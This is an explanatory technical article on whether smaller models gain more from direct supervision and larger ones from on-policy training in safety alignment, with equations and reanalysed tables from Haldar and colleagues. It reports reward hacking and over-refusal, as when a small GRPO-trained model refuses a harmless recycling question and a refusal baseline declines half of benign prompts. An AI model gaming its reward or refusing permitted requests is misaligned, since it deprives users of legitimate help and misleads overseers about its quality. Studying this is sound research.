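# Model size and the choice between on-policy training and direct supervision in safety alignment

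## On-policy training, direct supervision and model capacity

Safety alignment trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. It takes place during post-training, when developers shape how the model responds to people. This follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. After pretraining, the model assigns some probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the model's policy, and safety alignment changes it by shifting probability from harmful answers to safe ones.

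Safety alignment starts with a model of a given size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and a set of safety prompts, often with answers attached. The developer then chooses a training method. Direct supervision uses answers, or pairs of better and worse answers, fixed before training begins. On-policy training has the model write answers as it learns, then scores or corrects them. On-policy training takes more compute because the model must keep generating text throughout, whereas direct supervision can reuse a fixed dataset across many runs.

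In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and suggested that smaller models may gain more from direct supervision, while larger ones can benefit from exploration, that is, from sampling their own answers and reinforcing those that score well. If so, cheap experiments on small models could mislead people who train large ones. But "on-policy" and "capacity" each have several meanings, and what the suggestion implies depends on which meanings are intended.

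### Two prompts, four methods

Haldar and colleagues print two prompts that make a convenient test pair. A good model refuses the first, a request to generate fake credit card numbers, and answers the second, a question about how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** needs a reference answer for each: a refusal for the credit cards, a few helpful sentences for the recycling. Training then minimizes

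$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reference answer and $|y|$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ its policy, so $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the reference's next token given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to every reference token. It weights each token equally and doesn't use answers the model would have written itself. If the model tends to open with "Sure, here are", SFT makes that opening less likely but doesn't train the model to recover after writing it.

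The next two methods start from comparisons. A person, or another model, sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better, $y_w$, and the worse, $y_l$. For the credit cards $y_w$ might be a refusal and $y_l$ a list of numbers; for the recycling question a refusal would be $y_l$. Such pairs can train a reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its loss is

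$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then stands in for the human judge, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

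$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two models match and grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single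 high-scoring answer. Suppose a reward model scores any polite refusal well. The penalty then discourages the policy from starting to refuse recycling questions, because the reference model almost never refuses them, but if $\beta$ is low enough, the gain in reward may still outweigh the penalty.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)**, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So the policy can take the reward model's place in the comparison loss. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which training has made an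 answer more likely. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log h_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log h_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Unlike SFT, DPO learns from bad answers, but only from those in the dataset. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the consequence in *Ultra-DPO*. On a standard set of human comparisons, DPO's accuracy at ranking unseen pairs kept rising while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. But early on, before the policy had drifted far, DPO won more often than an on-policy method at the same KL divergence.

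**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is that on-policy method. It samples a group of $G$ answers to a prompt from the current policy, has a reward model or a fixed rule score them, and gives answer $i$ with score $r_i$ the standardized advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the model writes eight answers to the credit card prompt, two of them refusals that score 1 and six compliant answers that score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each refusal gets +1.73 and each compliant answer −0.58. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero. Token $t$ of answer $i$ then contributes the term

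$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big).$$

Training averages these terms over the tokens of each answer and then over the group, subtracts the drift penalty $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and adjusts the policy to maximize the result.

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping, with a small constant $\epsilon$, removes the incentive to move that ratio far in one round. In the basic version, every token of an answer shares one advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt and a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the KL penalty. Two experiments that both report "GRPO" may therefore differ greatly in how strongly they keep the model close to its starting point.

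Haldar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with a learned reward model, and it refused both prompts in the test pair. It told the person asking about recycling that it could not support something that "violates human rights". They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without making the improvement the reward was meant to measure. Their hybrid loss, f-HAL, which adds direct supervision to an on-policy term, produced a model that responded correctly to both prompts.

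**On-policy self-distillation** needs neither a reward model nor reference answers. The model writes an answer to the bare prompt, and a frozen copy of the model reads the same prompt with extra text in front. At each token of the answer, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts a refusal instruction before harmful prompts and an instruction to be helpful before harmless ones, while *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a written safety policy. If the model begins its answer to a harmful prompt about credit cards with "Sure, here are", the copy's probabilities provide a correction at that point. On a harmless question about recycling, the copy's probabilities are mostly close to the model's own.

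### Three choices inside "on-policy"

SFT and GRPO differ in who wrote the answers, whether the answers are fresh, and how much feedback each answer carries. The usual terms cover only some of these differences. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, uses "on-policy" and "off-policy" only for where the answers come from, and "offline" and "online" for whether data collection is fixed or continuing. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) is stricter and counts an answer from an earlier version of the same model as stale, even if the answer is scored again.

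| Method | Who wrote the answers | Sampled afresh during training? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on supplied answers | People or another model | No | A target for every token |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | The model, before training | No | A target for every token |
| DPO on a public dataset | Usually other models | No | One comparison per pair |
| Online DPO | The current model | Yes | One comparison per pair |
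| GRPO | The current model | Yes | Usually one score per answer |
| On-policy self-distillation | The current model | Yes | A target for every token |

How on-policy DPO is depends on where its preference pairs come from. Rafailov and colleagues intended both answers in a pair to come from the reference model, which is also the model that training starts from, so the data are nearly on-policy at the first step and become less so as training continues. Many teams download public pairs instead. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a second copy of the model writes the answers, and the experimenters control how on-policy they are by updating that copy every $s$ steps, with $s=1$ fully online. *DeepSeekMath* contains a fairly clean test of how much this matters. Its researchers fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, generated either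 by the starting model or by the current one. The two versions performed similarly at first, but the one trained on the current model's answers did much better later. This makes sense, because the starting model and the current one are nearly identical until training changes the model.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Learning from a teacher's answers is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice never reaches. Distillation on the student's own answers is closer to having every move graded. The post quotes figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who reached 67.6% on a mathematics competition with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4% with 1,800 hours of on-policy distillation. Both methods train on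 the model's own answers, so the source of the answers cannot explain the gap. Denser feedback may explain it, though the teacher also had knowledge that a right-or-wrong score cannot convey. The developers of MiMo and GLM-5 also use on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026).

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter students to match 8-billion-parameter teachers, varying whether the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy) wrote the training answers. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of the KL divergence (whether it averages over the teacher's preferred tokens or the student's) made a larger difference, as did the learning rate (the size of each training step). Scores on unrelated tasks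 changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, regardless of who wrote the answers. This is hard to reconcile with *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which attributes the smaller forgetting seen in reinforcement learning to on-policy data.

In the one safety comparison here, *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), students learned from a single teacher that had safety built into its pretraining. Students that trained on their own answers resisted attacks better than those that trained on the teacher's answers, and training on the teacher's answers could leave a student less resistant than ordinary safety post-training did. This may be compatible with the findings of Piskorz and colleagues, who worked on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions and also found that student-written answers helped on harder variants of the arithmetic task. Attack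 prompts usually look unlike the training prompts, so a safety test may resemble those harder variants more than the standard ones.

He and colleagues also note that DPO learns from people's actual choices, while RLHF learns from a reward model's prediction of those choices. In mathematics a program can check the final answer, but no such check exists for whether a refusal was appropriate. A safety experiment that compares DPO on public preference pairs with GRPO using a reward model therefore changes the source of the answers, how recently they were generated, the form of the feedback and its reliability at once. If the gap between the two methods varies with model size, any of these differences could be responsible.

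### Four meanings of "capacity"

Haldar and colleagues write that exploration helps "when the model has sufficient capacity". They varied parameter count, so capacity here means parameter count unless a source measures something else. That number is easy to observe but does little to explain why a larger model would behave differently.

**Pretraining compute** is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so models of the same size can differ in it. *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion further tokens, many of them mathematical. After instruction tuning, the model outperformed a 67-billion-parameter general chat model from the same company on the MATH benchmark, solving 46.8% of the problems compared with 32.6%.

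**Following instructions in the prompt** matters most for self-distillation, because the frozen copy is useful as a teacher only if the extra text in its prompt changes its behaviour. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts on which the added text turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. It ranged from 9% to 78% among the instructions they selected for training. The flip rate is better suited to choosing between instructions for one model than to comparing models, since a model that already refuses 90% of harmful prompts cannot score above 10%, however well it follows instructions.

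**Coverage** is how much probability the starting policy already gives to good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it through

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is a source of good answers and $\hat\pi$ is the model. The formula gives the share of good answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the source is, so a low value means good coverage. The paper proves that drawing about $N$ answers and keeping the best needs a low value. For GRPO the link is plausible but less well understood. Better pretraining does not necessarily improve coverage. In the paper's graph-reasoning experiment, the model's fit to its training data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse.

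Two sizes of one model family will often differ in all four respects, and the remedy for a failure depends on which difference caused it. Some SFT beforehand may fix a small model that fails at exploration for lack of coverage, but if the model fails because it has too few parameters, its owner needs a bigger model or a different method.

### Scoring safety

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that obtain a harmful answer. *SafeEvo* (2026) has a typical setup. It uses refusals for SFT and safety preference pairs for DPO. A separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judges the answers to harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. Prompts from XSTest and BeaverTails measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and tests of mathematics, general knowledge and common sense show whether the model has kept its abilities. Other experiments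 add attacks in which a program searches for text that stops the model from refusing.

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and real training runs move towards that extreme. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a baseline called DirectRefusal, which fine-tunes a model on blunt refusals. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut harmful answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 54% to 0.6% but raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 0.4% to 50%. Ability tests do not reliably detect such over-refusal. On Qwen3-8B, the same baseline raised over-refusal from 0.4% to 37.6% while the average reasoning score rose by almost two points, because mathematics problems do not trigger refusals even in an overcautious model.

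The paper's "average safety error" can hide over-refusal because it is the mean of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate. A model that refused every prompt would score 0 on each harmful-answer rate and 100 on over-refusal, for an average of 25. That would beat six of the eight training methods tested on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Comparing the safety of two methods therefore requires reporting harmful-answer and over-refusal rates separately.

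### Size effect and crossover

Let $D$ be GRPO's error minus the error of a direct-supervision method on the same model. A size effect means that $D$ changes as models grow. A crossover means that it changes sign, so that the better method becomes the worse one. The same paper has examples of both, with two forms of SFT (STAR-1 and SafeKey) as the direct methods:

| Average safety error (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
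|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.94 | 15.52 |
| STAR-1 | 20.36 | 15.44 |
| SafeKey | 17.33 | 17.33 |

GRPO trails STAR-1 by 4.58 points on the smaller model but by only 0.08 on the larger one. The choice between them therefore matters little at the larger size, but there is still no reason to switch to GRPO, and these results don't establish that it would overtake STAR-1 on an even larger model. Against SafeKey, $D$ goes from +7.61 to −1.81, so the recommended method changes with model size.

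The reversal is fragile, though. Much of GRPO's bad result at 4 billion parameters comes from StrongREJECT, where the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% before any training to 32% after GRPO. Without that benchmark, the averages are 22.6 for GRPO and 22.0 for SafeKey on the smaller model, and 19.9 and 21.5 on the larger. GRPO's lead on the larger model comes almost entirely from its lower over-refusal rate, 2.0% against SafeKey's 8.8%. The average of the three harmful-answer rates differs by less than 0.2 points between the two 8-billion-parameter models.

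## The 2026 experiment that suggested larger models gain from exploration

Haldar and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using the same 22 methods on each. Three methods, DPO, BCO and KTO, were existing forms of direct supervision. BCO and KTO learn from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The fourth method was GRPO. The other 18 were versions of their own loss, f-HAL, which can run as pure direct supervision, pure on-policy training or an even mixture of the two. They combined each of these three modes with six measures of how far good answers differ from bad ones.

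The suggestion about model size comes from comparing the even mixture with the pure direct version. At 7 billion parameters the mixture usually scored higher, which the researchers take as a sign that "added exploration improves performance when sufficient model capacity is available". At 1.5 billion, they write that direct methods "remain slightly stronger overall", "suggesting that stronger supervision is preferable when model expressivity is constrained". Their cautious wording is appropriate because the margins are so small that which version does better depends partly on how one computes the score.

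### What an f-divergence does here

An f-divergence is a number for how much two probability distributions differ. Take the good answers to the credit card prompt as one distribution, $\mathcal{D}^+$, consisting mostly of refusals, and the bad answers as another, $\mathcal{D}^-$, consisting mostly of lists of numbers. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the two distributions give to an answer, the divergence between them is

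$$D_f(\mathcal{D}^+\,\|\,\mathcal{D}^-) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}^-}\left[f\!\left(\frac{p^+(y)}{p^-(y)}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Two identical distributions have a ratio of 1 everywhere and so a divergence of zero. Choosing $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives the KL divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives Pearson's $\chi^2$. The other four choices in the experiment are Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon (JS), reverse KL and total variation (TV).

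Nobody can list the probability of every possible answer, but there is a way around that. Give each answer a score $T(y)$ by any rule that keeps the scores within a permitted range. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[T(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[f^*(T(y))] \le D_f(\mathcal{D}^+\,\|\,\mathcal{D}^-),$$

where $f^*(v)=\sup_t\,(vt-f(t))$ is a companion function computed from $f$. The best scoring rule makes the two sides equal. Searching for a rule that makes the left side large therefore measures the divergence and, along the way, produces a scorer that tells good answers from bad ones.

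The language model itself can be that scorer. DPO already uses the quantity $u_\theta(y)=\beta\log h_\theta(y)$, which is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. Haldar and colleagues pass it through an increasing function $g$ to keep it in range, and obtain the direct loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\big[g(u_\theta(y))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\big[f^*(g(u_\theta(y)))\big].$$

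FDO stands for f-divergence optimizer. Lowering this loss makes good answers likelier and bad answers rarer, and the choice of $f$ decides how hard training pushes on each. With the functions $g$ in the paper, the KL version works out as

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[u_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[e^{u_\theta-1}],$$

and the reverse KL version as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}[e^{-u_\theta}] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}[u_\theta] - 1.$$

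At the start, $u_\theta$ is zero for every answer. KL then pushes good answers up with a constant force of 1 and bad answers down with a force of only 0.37, which fades as they become rarer. Reverse KL pushes bad answers down with a constant force of 1, while its upward push on good answers fades. Reverse KL's pattern looks preferable for safety training, where the bad answers include the harmful ones. This may partly explain why the direct reverse KL version scored far above the direct KL version at both sizes (63.9 against 51.2 on the larger model, 57.1 against 40.7 on the smaller).

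*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang et al., 2024) had already used f-divergences in language model training, in the penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference model. f-HAL instead uses them to measure the gap between good and bad answers.

### From scored samples to a hybrid loss

On-policy training has no supplied good and bad answers, so f-GRPO sorts the model's own. Like GRPO, it samples $G$ answers from the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and turns their reward scores $r_i$ into advantages $A_i$. Above-average answers then play the part of $\mathcal{D}^+$ and the rest play the part of $\mathcal{D}^-$:

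$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-GRPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{1+\beta^{-1}}{G}\,\psi_i, \qquad \psi_i = \begin{cases} w_i^+\, g(u_\theta(y_i)) & \text{if } A_i > 0,\\ w_i^-\, f^*(g(u_\theta(y_i))) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The weights correct for how often the policy writes each answer:

$$w_i^{\pm} = \frac{e^{\pm r_i}/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j} e^{\pm r_j}/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}.$$

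Suppose the model writes four answers to the credit card prompt, one refusal that scores 1 and three compliant answers that score 0. The refusal's advantage is again +1.73. If all four answers were equally probable, the refusal's weight would be 0.48. If the refusal were a tenth as probable as each of the others, its weight would be 0.90. So the loss most strongly reinforces good answers that the model rarely gives, when they are sampled. But the probabilities of whole answers can differ by far more than a factor of ten, in which case a single improbable answer may get nearly all the weight in its group.

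The hybrid loss joins the two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-HAL}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-GRPO}}.$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives pure direct supervision, and $\lambda=0$ gives pure on-policy training. The hybrid runs use $\lambda=0.5$, which gives the two parts equal coefficients, but their effective weights differ. In the example with four equally probable answers and the experiment's $\beta=0.1$, the sampled refusal has a multiplier of $1.73 \times 11/4 \times 0.48 \approx 2.3$ in f-GRPO, while a good answer from the dataset has a multiplier of 1 in FDO.

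Haldar and colleagues prove that f-GRPO, with an infinitely large group and their choice of $g$, raises the average reward every round until the policy gives only answers with the highest possible score. Ordinary GRPO always leaves some probability on below-average answers. The guarantee is attractive in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but less reassuring with a learned reward model, which may overrate the highest-scoring answer. The matching guarantee for the hybrid explicitly requires that a better answer never receive a lower reward than a worse one, and reward hacking occurs largely because this condition fails.

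These theorems don't include the number of parameters. They assume that training finds the best possible policy for each loss, whatever the model, so only the experiment supports the suggestion about capacity.

### Two policies and one reward model

Both Qwen2.5 models had only been pretrained. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered a question about the colour of the sky, but then continued with an unrelated Python exercise. Safety training therefore had to teach the models to answer a question and stop, as well as which questions to refuse.

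The supplied answers came from a compliance–refusal dataset, in which the good answer is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful reply for harmless ones. Largely the same team, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), introduced the dataset in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* and found that such data made models safer than ordinary preference data did. The on-policy runs for both policy sizes used feedback from DeBERTa-v3-large, a reward model with a few hundred million parameters trained on human comparisons released by Anthropic and OpenAI.

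Changing $\lambda$ therefore changes both the feedback and the source of the answers. Only the hybrid uses both the curated answers and the reward model's scores, so it could beat the direct version because of exploration or because it has a second source of information about what people prefer.

Training used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, with rank 64 at both model sizes. On-policy runs sampled four answers per prompt, compared with 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. With groups that small, standardizing the scores can magnify trivial differences. For example, four nearly identical refusals scoring 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which are about as large as they would be if one answer were a refusal and another a list of card numbers.

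Haldar and colleagues then measured robustness and utility. Robustness has four parts:

- the success rate of attacks on AdvBench requests with text from GCG, a program that searches for strings that make a model comply;
- the success rate of attacks in SALAD, which come from four attack programs and transfer from other models;
- accuracy on ToxiGen, where the model has to say whether a statement is harmful;
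- latent separation, which is how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie in the model's internal representation.

Utility is the average score on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and MuSR (multistep reasoning). The total score is the mean of robustness and utility. None of the tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

### On-policy training alone lost at both sizes

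Averaging the published results over the six divergences gives the following picture. Higher totals are better, and lower attack rates are better.

| Version of f-HAL | Total, 1.5B | Total, 7B | GCG success (%), 1.5B | GCG success (%), 7B | SALAD success (%), 1.5B | SALAD success (%), 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ($\lambda=1$) | 48.4 | 58.3 | 19.0 | 10.5 | 40.4 | 35.5 |
| Hybrid ($\lambda=0.5$) | 47.2 | 59.9 | 18.2 | 7.7 | 44.5 | 31.5 |
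| On-policy ($\lambda=0$) | 30.0 | 45.1 | 82.0 | 33.0 | 65.8 | 57.7 |

Pure on-policy training trails direct supervision by 18 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger. It does worse for every divergence at both sizes, by at least 6.9 points. Any evidence the experiment provides for exploration therefore applies only to adding it to direct supervision. Replacing direct supervision with f-GRPO would have made the 7-billion-parameter model less safe.

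On-policy training improved a great deal with size. Its GCG attack rate fell from 82% to 33%, while the rate for direct supervision fell from 19% to 10.5%. This is a size effect without a crossover, as described in the previous section. The effect was much smaller on SALAD, where the gap between the two methods narrowed only from 25 points to 22.

The researchers blame reward hacking for the poor on-policy results and consider it worse in the small model because of its "limited capacity". Their example is the 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO model, which refused a harmless recycling question as well as the credit card request. But excessive refusal does not explain this model's results, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack, and 98% of GCG attacks and 97% of SALAD attacks succeeded against this one. It also scored only 2.5% on IFEval, while every other 1.5-billion-parameter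 model scored at least 25%. The model had probably lost much of its ability to respond to what a prompt asks, and some of its odd replies may have counted as successful attacks because they contained no recognizable refusal. It still scored 28.1% on MMLU-Pro, less than a point below the best result at this size.

On-policy training sometimes works at this size. The same paper trains Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. After GRPO on the LIMR dataset, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 21% to 72% on the GSM8K benchmark and from 26% to 61% on MATH500. The larger model's accuracy rose from 20% to 80% and from 23% to 68%. The larger model gained more, but the smaller one also learned from its own answers. These models differ from the earlier ones and had specialized pretraining, so the comparison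 does not isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the results make the learned reward model at least as plausible an explanation for the earlier failure as the parameter count.

In the mathematics runs, f-GRPO's advantage over GRPO does not appear to grow with model size. Across three training datasets and six divergences, f-GRPO had the better overall score in 14 of 18 comparisons on the smaller model and 12 of 18 on the larger.

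### The hybrid against its direct counterpart

For each divergence, the hybrid and direct versions differ only in $\lambda$, so the fairest comparison is between the two members of each pair. Haldar and colleagues do not print these differences. Subtracting the totals in their tables gives:

| Divergence | Direct, 1.5B | Hybrid, 1.5B | Difference, 1.5B | Direct, 7B | Hybrid, 7B | Difference, 7B |
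|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 53.15 | 50.99 | −2.16 | 56.85 | 56.16 | −0.69 |
| JS | 47.30 | 44.05 | −3.25 | 52.97 | 56.80 | +3.83 |
| KL | 40.65 | 41.19 | +0.54 | 51.23 | 53.28 | +2.05 |
| $\chi^2$ | 46.86 | 46.05 | −0.81 | 66.12 | 62.29 | −3.83 |
| Reverse KL | 57.06 | 55.37 | −1.69 | 63.86 | 66.30 | +2.44 |
| TV | 45.11 | 45.49 | +0.38 | 58.49 | 64.30 | +5.81 |
| Mean | 48.36 | 47.19 | −1.17 | 58.25 | 59.86 | +1.60 |

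On average, the results fit the suggestion, since the small model did about a point worse with on-policy training added and the large one did a point and a half better. The pattern is less consistent across individual divergences. The better method changes with model size only for JS and reverse KL. KL and TV favour the hybrid at both sizes, while Hellinger and $\chi^2$ favour direct supervision at both. For $\chi^2$, the hybrid's disadvantage is larger on the bigger model.

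The choice of divergence also matters far more than the choice between hybrid and direct. Among the direct versions on the 7-billion-parameter model, the best total is 15 points above the worst. The best direct version, which uses $\chi^2$, scores 66.12, and the best hybrid version, which uses reverse KL, scores 66.30. That 0.18-point difference hardly justifies the extra compute the hybrid needs for on-policy sampling.

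"Direct supervision" in this comparison also means FDO, the researchers' own direct method. On the small model, all six versions of the hybrid beat the established direct methods DPO (30.3) and KTO (35.0), and four of the six beat BCO (44.3), another established method. For someone with a small model, the result is therefore no reason to prefer DPO to the hybrid, though it is a weak reason to prefer direct reverse KL to everything else.

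### A score that depends on the other methods

The total has a peculiarity that affects these comparisons. Latent separation is a distance with no natural maximum, so it needs rescaling before it can enter an average with percentages. Haldar and colleagues rescale it at each model size so that the lowest value counts as 0 and the highest as 100:

$$\text{Robustness} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\,100\,\frac{D_B - D_{\min}}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}} + (100 - \text{GCG}) + (100 - \text{SALAD}) + \text{ToxiGen}\right].$$

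Here $D_B$ is the Bhattacharyya distance between the harmful and harmless prompts, which grows as the two clusters move apart relative to their spread. A method's robustness score depends on which other methods are in the table, so adding one with very high separation would lower every other method's total.

The separation scale also differs between model sizes. On the larger model, it runs from 2.48, the separation before training, to 18.04, which the TV hybrid reached. On the smaller model, the top is 22.11, from direct reverse KL. The paper describes the untrained smaller model, at 1.16, as the zero point, but the published averages match only if the zero is GRPO's 0.66. With that zero, one unit of separation adds 0.58 points to the total on the smaller model, compared with 0.80 on the larger, so the rise in a method's total from one size to the other has no clear meaning. Comparing methods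 on the same model is safer, but separation still counts for an eighth of each total.

It is debatable whether separation belongs in a safety score. Haldar and colleagues reported in 2025 that it is a statistically significant indicator of safety and that compliance–refusal data increase it. But it is an indirect measure, and there is less need for one where attack rates are available. In the $\chi^2$ pair on the larger model, the hybrid's separation is much lower (12.48 against 17.33). This lowers its total score by 3.9 points, slightly more than the amount by which it trails the other version. Yet GCG attacks never succeeded against either version, and SALAD attacks succeeded slightly less often against the hybrid.

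Excluding separation from the totals makes the hybrid's advantage on the 7-billion-parameter model smaller but more consistent. It leads for all six divergences, by 0.1 to 2.9 points and by 1.1 on average. On the smaller model, most of the hybrid's disadvantage disappears. It leads for three divergences (Hellinger, KL and $\chi^2$) and trails for the other three, with an average deficit of only 0.2 points.

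### Attack success on its own

The simplest test is whether attacks succeed. The differences below are again the hybrid's attack success rate minus the direct version's, so a negative number means that adding on-policy training made the model harder to attack.

| Divergence | GCG, 1.5B | GCG, 7B | SALAD, 1.5B | SALAD, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | +6.15 | −2.49 | −15.80 | −0.48 |
| JS | −3.60 | −2.53 | +15.66 | −5.20 |
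| KL | −7.50 | −2.40 | +2.42 | −4.04 |
| $\chi^2$ | −0.30 | 0.00 | +2.92 | −1.50 |
| Reverse KL | −5.00 | −1.16 | +9.14 | −4.00 |
| TV | +5.11 | −8.18 | +10.16 | −9.00 |
| Mean | −0.86 | −2.79 | +4.08 | −4.04 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the hybrid does better than its direct counterpart in every comparison except one, where both score zero. This is the paper's best evidence that exploration helped the larger model, and it shows the benefit more clearly than the total score does.

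The smaller model's results depend on the attack. The hybrid does better for four of the six divergences against GCG but for only one against SALAD. On average, the hybrid is four points better against SALAD on the larger model and four points worse on the smaller one. If the experiment shows a crossover, it's in resistance to SALAD's transferred attacks.

On ToxiGen, the hybrid is more accurate than the direct version for all six divergences at both sizes, but here its lead is larger on the small model, 3.9 points against 0.8. This is weak evidence, because the small models score between 44% and 51% on a question with two possible answers, about what guessing would give. Even at 7 billion parameters, four models have exactly the same ToxiGen accuracy, 56.91%, although their GCG attack rates range from 0% to 56%. They may have been giving nearly every statement the same label.

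The lack of an over-refusal test matters most for the Hellinger hybrid on the smaller model. SALAD attacks succeeded against it 9.9% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the direct version, which looks like a large gain from exploration. But its IFEval score also fell, from 33.2% to 27.6%, so the model may have learned to recognize attacks or may have become less willing to follow instructions in general.

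### One run per method

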